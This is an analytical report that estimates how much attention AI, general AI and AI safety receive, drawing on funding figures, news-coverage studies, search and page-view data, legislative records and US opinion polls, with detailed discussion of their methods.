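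Ending the speech programme looks more like a mistake. One of its projects led directly to the best-selling dictation software of the late 1990s. But that project's researchers went to IBM, which continued to fund speech research, and DARPA returned to the field in 1984. The gap in public funding may therefore have delayed the technology by only a few years.

### Why general AI has no budget line

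Stanford HAI's 25 areas of investment don't include AGI, and public research agencies mostly pay for specific subjects such as speech, vision or robotics. This may not be a sign of neglect, because funders need to be able to tell whether a project has succeeded, and people don't agree on what would count as AGI. Some projects are also hard to classify. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence raised $600 million to build general-purpose "brains" for robots, which could count as either AGI research or robotics.

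Another method is to add up the money of companies that say they are trying to build AGI. OpenAI's $40 billion round and the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025 together equal about 15% of that year's private investment. Google and Meta have also named general AI as a goal, and including their 2026 capital spending would add $330 billion to $350 billion.

That estimate is certainly too high. Google would need enormous data centres for its search engine and cloud customers even if nobody there believed in AGI. A stricter estimate would include only spending on research computing, which was about $12 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Even this sum covers plenty of work on coding assistants and other products that the companies would want anyway.

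The best measure would be how much less these companies would spend if they gave up on AGI and only tried to sell useful software. Outsiders can't observe that, but if only a tenth of the $12 billion depended on the goal of AGI, that would still be over $1 billion a year, about as much as the whole world spends on AI safety. It is therefore hard to argue that AGI lacks money, except for approaches that the large companies don't pursue, such as designs for a complete artificial mind.

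### What AI safety receives

Charitable funding for AI safety is the best documented. Manifund, a platform for donating to such projects, lists 13 funders, including itself. Their grants total about $566 million for 2025, and Manifund expects about $1.85 billion for 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, provided $409 million of the 2025 total. About $85 million of that came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, so counting only AI safety would bring the total closer to $480 million. Most of the other funders have wider interests too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86% of the money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, went to AI. But Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants, which lowers the total.

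The figure for 2026 is much less certain. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient planned to spend on all catastrophic risks. By the start of November, Coefficient's database and announcements accounted for only about $527 million. Another $250 million is Manifund's guess for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation has said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, partly for biosecurity and for AI's effects on young people, but it hasn't published a list of recipients.

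Some donations also appear twice, because a few of the funders mainly pass on money from others. If one counts only the $527 million and the $130 million, and leaves out two such funders, the 2026 total falls to about $1.2 billion, which is still at least twice the 2025 total.

Very few people decide where this money goes. Coefficient gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier version of the list posted in July, noted that almost all the big donors had been in the field for years, and that public concern about AI had not yet brought in many new ones.

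This may change as people who have become rich from AI start to give money away. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that donors could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and tries to model how much would reach AI safety. If 2% of the money did, AI safety would receive $0.7 billion to $2 billion a year. But these estimates depend on share prices that can fall and on pledges that donors may not keep.

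Estimates of how much companies spend on safety are mostly guesswork. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page that shows no source for its figures, puts this spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025. That range is plausible if Olson's count of about 373 safety staff at four companies is right and each costs $1 million to $2 million a year in pay and computing. McAleese estimates far fewer technical safety staff, and at the same cost per person, three of those companies would spend only $85 million to $170 million.

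The higher range also includes training models on people's ratings of their answers. Companies count this as safety work, since it teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but they would do it anyway because it makes chatbots more pleasant to use.

The wiki's figure for governments is $100 million to $200 million. Individual grants are small by industry standards. AI Forge, an American programme that funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems, offers awards of about $1.5 million each. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. That value presumably reflects what customers would pay, and the computing power probably costs Nvidia much less to provide.

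The three sources total about $1 billion to $1.5 billion for 2025. The lower figure uses the strict count of charitable money and the bottom of the wiki's ranges, and the higher figure uses the full $566 million and the top of those ranges. University research is not a separate item because grants pay for much of it.

AI safety alone now receives more money than the American government spent on all AI research in 1988, near the height of the boom. The government spent $274 million that year, which is worth about $750 million today.

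### Safety as a share of AI spending

The simplest denominator is all corporate investment in AI. Spending on AI research is much harder to use as a denominator, because nobody publishes a worldwide total.

A low estimate starts with the $12 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research computing. If all other companies together spent the same amount, and salaries and public grants added only $6 billion, the total would be $30 billion. A high estimate starts with the same $12 billion and adds the roughly $93 billion that Alphabet and Meta spend on all their research and development, plus $15 billion for everyone else, for a total of $120 billion. Both are rough guesses, but the true figure probably lies between them.

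| Compared with | Amount | If safety gets $1 billion | If safety gets $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment | $581.7 billion | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Private investment only | $344.7 billion | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| Research, high estimate | $120 billion | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Research, low estimate | $30 billion | 3.3% | 5% |

Safety's share therefore ranges from 0.17% to 5%, a factor of about 29. Most of this range comes from the choice of denominator. Dividing by research instead of all investment changes the share by a factor of 5 to 19, while uncertainty about safety spending changes it by a factor of 1.5.

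The research figures are the relevant ones for seeing how researchers and their funders divide their effort. They roughly agree with the paper counts, in which safety made up about 2% of AI research in ETO's broad catalogue and 6.1% of papers at the leading conferences in 2025. This is some reassurance that the guesses aren't wildly wrong.

The comparison with all investment is more relevant to people who worry that companies are building and selling AI faster than anyone can make it safe. But a low percentage doesn't prove them right. A data centre costs billions whether or not its software is safe. If the price of chips doubled, safety's share of total spending would fall even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

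Safety's share probably rose in 2026. Charitable funding for safety at least doubled, even on the cautious count, while the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year before. The difference in growth is small, and it depends on guesses about how much a handful of donors will have given by the end of December.

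## Measuring news coverage and online interest

About one in 13 Wall Street Journal articles dealt with risks from AI in 2025, up from about one in 320 in 2016, so the paper hardly seems to neglect the subject. But much of the press's attention to AI goes to companies, their products and jobs. In a large international sample of articles that report harm from AI, about a quarter mention economic harm and 7% mention a threat to humanity as a whole.

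### From an archive to a count

Counting news stories is much like counting papers. Researchers choose outlets and an archive, search for certain words, divide the number of matches by the number of articles those outlets published, and read a sample of the matches to see what they are about. Commercial archives such as Factiva have the full text of major newspapers. GDELT, a free database that monitors online news in many languages, covers far more websites but mostly provides links. Media Cloud, an open research project, keeps lists of news outlets by country. For long periods, a single newspaper's own archive is often best, because the set of outlets doesn't change.

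A study of news coverage can lose most of its articles during collection. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied coverage in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They chose search terms by searching The New York Times for "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence" and taking the most frequent relevant phrases from the articles. Terms from reports in a database of AI failures brought the total to 40. GDELT returned 921,057 links for these terms, but only 178,172 led to outlets on Media Cloud's list. The researchers could download 31,252 of those articles. The rest were no longer available or required payment or registration.

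The first number is therefore about thirty times the last, and someone could quote either as the amount of AI coverage. The final sample also leans towards free outlets, so it may miss much of what the big subscription newspapers publish.

The search words cause trouble too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched Factiva for "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" in 12 English-language news organisations from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They got 48,201 articles, some of which were about Air India. Many others mentioned AI only in passing. To find the articles that were really about AI, they tried four rules on 100 articles that people had already labelled:

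- AI is the main actor in the story, or the thing that people in it have opinions about.
- AI comes up in the first five sentences.
- The article mentions AI often enough.
- AI is one of the article's three central topics.

The rule about central topics agreed best with the labels. It left 8,924 articles, or 19% of the original total.

Searching only headlines would give another number, and it would miss a story headlined "Chip shares tumble" even if the story was entirely about AI. A report on a bank's profits may mention in its ninth paragraph that the bank is using AI to cut costs, but the story is not about AI. Counting mentions shows how far AI has spread into other news, while counting articles about AI is a better measure of how much space editors give the subject.

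As with papers, the share of articles that mention AI is a more reliable measure than the raw count, especially since archives add and lose outlets. But an archive may count the same news agency story fifty times if fifty websites carry it.

Researchers now often use language models to sort the articles. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) concludes from earlier work that these models do well on mechanical tasks but worse on nuanced ones. Reading a sample by hand is therefore most important for questions about tone or meaning. The sample doesn't have to be huge, but a small one gives only a rough estimate. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen articles are about AI, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

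### Thirty years of The New York Times

The best historical study is Fast and Horvitz (2016), *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every article that The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", of which there were just over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI.

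Even if all those paragraphs were relevant and each came from a different article, fewer than 0.3% of the newspaper's articles over the thirty years would have mentioned AI. The share fell from 1987, when the AI winter began, to its lowest point in 1995. American federal funding for AI was still growing in 1988, so the newspaper seems to have lost interest before the government did. Coverage rose sharply from late 2009.

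Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, but some fears became more common. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

That increase is based on only 231 mentions of losing control that the workers found in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about 80% of the marked paragraphs belonged in that category. Requiring two votes removed the false positives but missed 41% of the true cases. They found a similar rise in fears about control among Reddit users between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

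For earlier years, only short summaries of the newspaper's articles were available. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 summaries mentioned AI and 247 mentioned robots. The first mention of AI came in 1977. The full articles may have used the term sooner, but the newspaper gave AI very little attention under that name in the field's first twenty years.

### How much coverage there is now

Nobody seems to have published AI's share of all news for 2025 or 2026. The closest figure is from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which found that 7.70% of Wall Street Journal articles in 2025 covered AI risk. That share rose particularly sharply after 2022.

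AI's total share of the paper should be higher, since many stories about AI don't discuss its risks. But The Wall Street Journal writes more about companies and technology than most newspapers. The study also looked for risks that matter to investors, so many of these articles may be about threats to a company's profits. A general or local newspaper would probably have a much lower share.

*Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) has the largest recent collection, with 1,116,091 articles from November 2022 to June 2026, or about 25,000 a month. Each article matches one of 34 terms for generative AI and shows some sign of being about governance, such as a policy keyword. GDELT covers so many websites that these articles could still be a tiny share of the news.

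Some article totals don't measure how much coverage AI receives. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by Carma, a company that measures media coverage for businesses, is based on 12,000 articles from 2025. The follow-up, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), uses 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. Both totals average almost exactly 1,000 articles a month, presumably because Carma decided how many to analyse.

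### General AI and extreme risks in the news

There doesn't seem to be a published count of news stories about general AI either. A simple search for "AGI" would also return unrelated stories, as with Air India, because the abbreviation stands for adjusted gross income in American tax law. Researchers have counted stories about existential risk, which overlaps with general AI but isn't the same subject.

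Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest of these counts in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They downloaded 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one actual or possible harm, and to sort the harms into categories. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. An article can appear in more than one row.

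| Subject | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI-related articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk got less than a third as much coverage as economic harm, but nearly four times as much as environmental damage. The existential risk category was fairly broad and included nuclear war and cyber conflict after a loss of control over AI. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%), while left-leaning outlets wrote more about the environment.

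These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues compared the language model's choices with their own on 1,060 harms and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Such errors matter most for the rarest subjects, but they would have to be very large for existential risk to be the main theme of the coverage. Critics who think existential risk gets too much attention could reply that a famous scientist's front-page warning has more influence than ten stories about privacy, which can't be tested by counting articles.

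Coverage of risk also changes quickly with events. In the monthly data from Couaran and colleagues, the emphasis on risk and safety peaked in October 2023, the month before the first international AI Safety Summit. By June 2026 it had fallen to about 15% of that peak. Their risk category includes ordinary harms as well as existential ones, and they looked only at articles about governance. The Wall Street Journal was publishing more about AI risk in 2025 than ever before, so risk may have become a smaller share of a much larger body of coverage.

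Couaran and colleagues also found that 16.6% of their articles were about regulation, but warned that this figure is probably too high. They selected articles partly by searching for words about policy, so stories about regulation were more likely to be included.

### Who gets quoted

A subject can get a lot of coverage and still be covered badly. In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The researchers also thought that the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies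 that could solve almost any problem. If so, the British press was giving attention to general AI even in stories that never used the term.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that sentences about AI increasingly reported what someone had said. They think journalists were quoting experts, press releases and other commentators more often, and they also noticed more business and political figures in the coverage. More quotation could mean better reporting or just more publicity for the people quoted, depending on who they are.

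In Carma's 2025 sample, coverage was concentrated on a few companies and people. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic had 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33% and Elon Musk 27%, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and talks a lot about safety, had 4%. A large amount of AI news may therefore be mainly news about OpenAI.

But some of this coverage goes beyond advertising. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that found continuing struggles over AI between governments, companies, experts and citizens. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three.

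Coverage of AI can also look hostile because a newspaper's coverage is negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the same North American outlets' articles on other subjects were negative, so at least in this sample, their coverage of AI was somewhat less negative than the rest of their news. North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was. Negative coverage is therefore weak evidence that North American journalists are especially worried about AI.

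### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of AGI believe that people have a limited amount of concern, so those who worry about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

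The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in The New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

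Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the third, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

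The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had announced 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

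They asked the same question in the larger third experiment and found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Based on the statistics they report, the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect from reading a few headlines is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for years. And participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulation or the choice of experts.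 The AI Now Institute's complaint is largely about companies and governments, so the experiment tests only part of it.

### Searches, page views and posts

Search data should be closer to what the public cares about, because people choose what to look up. The usual source is Google Trends, which divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point is 100. It therefore doesn't give the number of searches.

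Suppose 2,000 out of 1 million searches in one week are for "ChatGPT", and 3,000 out of 2 million in a later week. The shares are 0.2% and 0.15%, so Google Trends would show 100 for the first week and 75 for the later one. Interest would seem to have fallen by a quarter, even though the number of searches for "ChatGPT" rose by half.

The scale also depends on what else is on the chart. If someone compares "AI safety" with "ChatGPT", the line for AI safety may stay near zero even if searches for it have increased tenfold. When "AI safety" is charted alone, a score of 100 can mean very few searches. Search terms can also have other meanings. "AI" is an ordinary word in Italian and part of the French for "I have", and searches for "AGI" in the United States may rise every spring because it also stands for "adjusted gross income", a figure people use in their tax returns. Choosing a topic instead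 of a search term helps, but then Google decides which searches belong to it.

Wikipedia publishes the actual number of views for each article, so one can add them up and compare subjects. It also tries to separate human readers from automated programs, though some programs are still counted as people. Views still have to be divided by a total, such as all views of Wikipedia in the same language. They have also become harder to interpret, because people can now ask a chatbot what AGI is without opening the article, so falling page views could mean that more people are using AI.

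Searches may largely follow the news. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* found that searches for ChatGPT and news stories about it followed nearly the same path in the first weeks after its release, apart from a peak in early December 2022 that appeared only in the news. This similarity can't show whether the news drove the searches or both responded to the product. Either way, search data probably adds less new evidence to news data than it seems to.

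Online forums let researchers measure AI posts as a share of all posts. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) found that posts matching a list of AI keywords made up 0.43% of all posts on the Reddit forum r/teenagers from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% from January to July 2026. The share was 2.5 times as high in 2026 partly because the forum had about a third fewer posts a month. The number of matching posts rose less, from about 260 a month to 430.

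### Mentions in legislatures

Politicians' attention matters because they can pass laws and spend public money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. It counted 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 total. The 2024 figure averages only about 25 per country, which is surprisingly low for a year of debates, probably because the count includes each sitting or document only once, however often AI comes up in it. The count is also not a share of all proceedings, so it can't show whether AI took time away from other subjects.

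By April 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) listed 67 countries whose parliaments had acted on AI, for example by holding an inquiry, reviewing a bill or setting up a working group. The list shows how widely the subject has spread, but it doesn't measure how much each parliament has done, because a country is included whether its parliament produced a single report or held a year of hearings.

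American state legislatures passed 150 laws related to AI in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020, according to Stanford HAI. The count includes only laws with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their final text, so it probably misses some related laws. It may also be inflated by laws that mention AI only briefly.

Hearings in the US Congress are a better record of who gets politicians' attention. The number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then to 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The number was 102 in 2025, so Congress has kept most of its new interest. Between 2017 and 2025, the general governance of AI drew 113 witnesses and national security drew 74. Stanford HAI's list of subjects has no category for general AI or catastrophic risk, so testimony about either is probably counted under general governance.

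Companies have gained the most from this attention, much as they did in the British press. Their share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. The share from charities, campaign groups and others rose from 26% to 38%, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. Congress may still be hearing from more academics than it did in 2017, because the total number of witnesses rose so much.

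## What opinion polls show about public attention

In September 2026, 1% of Americans named advances in technology as the most important problem facing the country. In October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Both numbers are probably about right, since most Americans express worry about AI when pollsters ask about it, but hardly any mention it unprompted.

### Awareness, use, opinion and salience

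Pollsters can ask whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, what they think of it, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues. These four measures can change independently, though people often group them as "public interest".

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Estimates of how many people use AI depend on what counts as use. In February 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Both surveys rely on people's own reports, so they miss use that people don't notice, such as reading an automatic summary above search results.

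Awareness is harder to measure. The 63% who have used AI must have heard of it, so awareness is at least that high. Another clue is how many people decline to answer a question. In September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and only about 1% gave none of those answers. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the start of June, about 12% gave none of them, probably because YouGov made it easier to answer "not sure". So up to one American in eight may have no real view on the pace of AI but will give one if "not sure" is harder to choose, which makes an opinion in a poll weak evidence that someone has thought about the subject.

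Opinion can also change while salience does not. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Yet no more than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem in any month from November 2025 to September 2026.

### Why one poll finds 1% and another 35%

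The 1% comes from a question that the polling company Gallup asks every month. Interviewers telephone about a thousand adults and ask the question without offering a list of answers. In May, the wording was "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). It came before the questions about the economy, so those couldn't have prompted people to name the economy.

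The 35% comes from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Respondents could count any number of listed issues among the most important for their vote. The table compares these results with the September results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for the subjects in both.

| Subject | Gallup, no list | AP-NORC, list | Second figure ÷ first |
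|---|---|---|---|
| The economy (all economic problems in Gallup's poll) | 31% | 85% | 2.7 |
| Cost of living | 13% | 84% | 6.5 |
| War in Iran (the Middle East in Gallup's poll) | 7% | 64% | 9 |
| Health care | 3% | 69% | 23 |
| AI (computers and technology in Gallup's poll) | 1% | 35% | 35 |

AI gains the most from the list, but it is not a special case. Because Gallup rounds its percentages, the true ratio for AI could be anywhere from about 23 to 70, and health care could have gained nearly as much. Americans care about health care despite the 3%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that health care was among the top three issues when Gallup asked voters in October to rate them.

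The two polls rank the five subjects in a fairly similar order, with the economy first and AI last in both. The gaps between subjects differ from one poll to the other and depend heavily on how the pollster asks the question.

One reason is the number of answers people gave. Gallup's percentages for September add up to 133%, so people gave about 1.3 answers each. AP-NORC's five figures add up to 337%, so people chose more than three of those subjects on average. A subject that many people rank fourth and nobody ranks first would do very badly in Gallup's poll and well in AP-NORC's. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked people to name five problems the government should work on, and health care was near the top, but only 4% named it in Gallup's poll that month.

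The list also matters because choosing "artificial intelligence" from a list takes much less thought than coming up with it unprompted on the telephone. A respondent may also infer that a subject must be important if a pollster has included it. Results on the economy from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, show how much the format can matter. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and 29% gave an economic answer. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that when Pew asked voters in October to rate issues one at a time, 84% called the economy very important to their vote. Economic worries were growing that year, but that can't explain a near tripling in three months.

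The exact wording seems to matter less. Pew's 29% is close to the 28% who named an economic problem to Gallup in July, even though Pew asked about candidates and Gallup asked about the country. Pew's 84% is also close to AP-NORC's 85%. But wording could matter more for AI than for the economy, because someone who hopes AI will cure diseases might call it an important issue but would not call it a problem.

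Finally, Gallup sorts the replies into categories, and none of them is for AI, although school shootings, police brutality and the situation with Russia have their own categories and often get less than 0.5%. The nearest category is "advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about phones or social media. Some worries about AI are probably counted elsewhere. For example, the fear that a robot will take someone's job might count under unemployment, and a complaint that a data centre has raised electricity bills might count under the cost of living.

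These choices could hide some concern about AI, but probably not much. In September, unemployment got 1% and miscellaneous non-economic answers got 5%. If all those answers had been about AI, and nobody had given two of them, the total would be 7%. A higher figure would require many people to blame AI for problems such as inflation or bad government.

Monthly changes in numbers this small mean very little. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people, and Gallup's category has moved between 1% and less than 0.5% for the past year. Some forecasters have still used it as an indicator of attention to AI. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, they estimated that the figure would be 1.15% by the end of 2025. The December result was 1%, so the forecast was accurate, but a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

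Gallup's figure is good evidence that very few Americans consider AI the country's biggest problem, but not that they are indifferent to it, because education, crime and the environment also got 1% each in September. AP-NORC's figure shows that about a third of adults will call AI important to their vote when they see it on a list. Most of them presumably chose the economy and the cost of living as well, so the figure doesn't show that a third of adults would switch candidates over AI.

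Political professionals seem to expect something in between. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November elections. Inflation was chosen by 93% and "artificial intelligence/data centers" by 6%, with little difference between the parties. These were guesses about voters, made in the spring, but staff who believe voters care more about other issues may spend less time on AI themselves.

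### What Americans think when asked

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought so in the September poll, while only 8% thought it was moving too slowly. YouGov found 65% and 1% around the start of June. The two pollsters used different methods, so the similar share who said "too fast" is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

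The two polls agree less about how far apart the parties are. YouGov found a gap of five percentage points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answering "too quickly". In AP-NORC's poll the gap was 22 points (76% and 54%). Some of the difference between the polls may come from their methods, but Republicans may also have changed their minds over the summer. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, saying it would give China an advantage. Another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also found a wide gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

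Support for safety measures is even higher and crosses party lines. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. In a Quinnipiac University poll that EconoTimes cites, 91% considered guardrails on AI important.

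Such questions are easy to agree with. Few people would tell an interviewer that AI should escape human control, so the 91% is weak evidence of how much anyone would give up for guardrails. Quinnipiac tried to include a drawback by asking whether people would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 86% said they would. But most people already think AI is developing too fast, so to them a slowdown would be a benefit. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept higher taxes, or a worse chatbot, in return for the standards.

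Some polls find more pessimism about AI's overall effect than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. About four in ten expected neither or weren't sure. Gallup found adults evenly divided over whether AI was a normal step in technology that would help people or a new kind of threat to society. Neither option suited people who expected AI to be mildly harmful. YouGov avoided this problem by letting people choose as many feelings as they liked from a list. In the spring, YouGov (2026) found that 54% felt "cautious" about advances in AI, while fewer chose the stronger words "concerned" (47%) and "sceptical" (38%).

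Jobs are the most concrete worry in these polls. In May, 65% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 18% said it would increase it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected fewer jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Far fewer workers, 27%, told Gallup they worried about their own jobs. Expecting fewer jobs isn't the same as worrying about them, but many people apparently expect AI to take someone else's job. This may help explain why so few name AI as the top problem, whereas rising prices already affect almost everyone.

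Many Americans do not yet favor either party on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), by contrast, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose the Republicans. Those two answers account for 97% of voters, so Fox evidently gave them little chance to answer "neither", and many may have named the party they usually vote for.

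### Polls about general AI

Nearly all these questions are about "AI", which most pollsters leave undefined. Many people probably think of chatbots, so a poll about AI can't show what the public thinks of AGI, or even whether people have heard of it. The AP-NORC question about human control is closer to a question about AGI, but it could also apply to a self-driving lorry.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a survey that addresses the subject more directly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers a polling firm collected that autumn from 2,000 American adults about their understanding of AI, the benefits and risks of advanced AI, when it might arrive and who should govern its development. A campaign group has an interest in the answers and can choose the questions, so the full wording matters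 even more than usual.

The stated margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, is also probably too small. A margin of 2.2 points is correct for a perfectly random sample of 2,000 people, but Bryson Gillette recruited respondents by text message and from an online panel, then weighted the answers to match the population, and weighting usually makes results less precise. AP-NORC's September poll had a slightly larger sample (2,140 people) but reported a margin of 2.9 points.

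Even an unbiased pollster would find it hard to ask about AGI. Many people will guess if the question doesn't define the term, and the answers depend on the definition if it does. "A system that can do most jobs as well as a person" might sound like a threat to someone's income, while "a system as intelligent as a person" might sound harmless or impossible. A similar change of wording shifted researchers' forecasts by decades, even though researchers know the subject far better than the public does.

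One solution is to ask people whether they have heard of AGI, then ask them to explain it in their own words, and only then define it and ask for their opinion. The first two answers would measure awareness, and the third would measure their reaction to the definition. Reliable figures for the first two are hard to find. Without them, a result such as "most people oppose AGI" shows what people think of a definition they have just read. That may still be useful to a government considering a law, but it isn't evidence that the public has been paying attention to AGI.

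### Other countries

The polls so far are all American, and Americans' top concern differs from that of most other countries. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries about their nation's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorts the answers into 12 broad categories, and the economy comes first worldwide. Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). To come first, a problem such as AI would therefore have to displace worries about the government in the United States and worries about wages or prices in most other countries.

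Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, which is enough to rank big concerns but too few to compare small ones. Suppose 1% of people in one country named AI and 2% did in another. The difference would be about ten people, with a margin of error of slightly more than one percentage point, so it could easily be due to chance. Showing that one country's public gives AI twice as much attention as another's would require much larger samples, or a question that leads more people to name AI.

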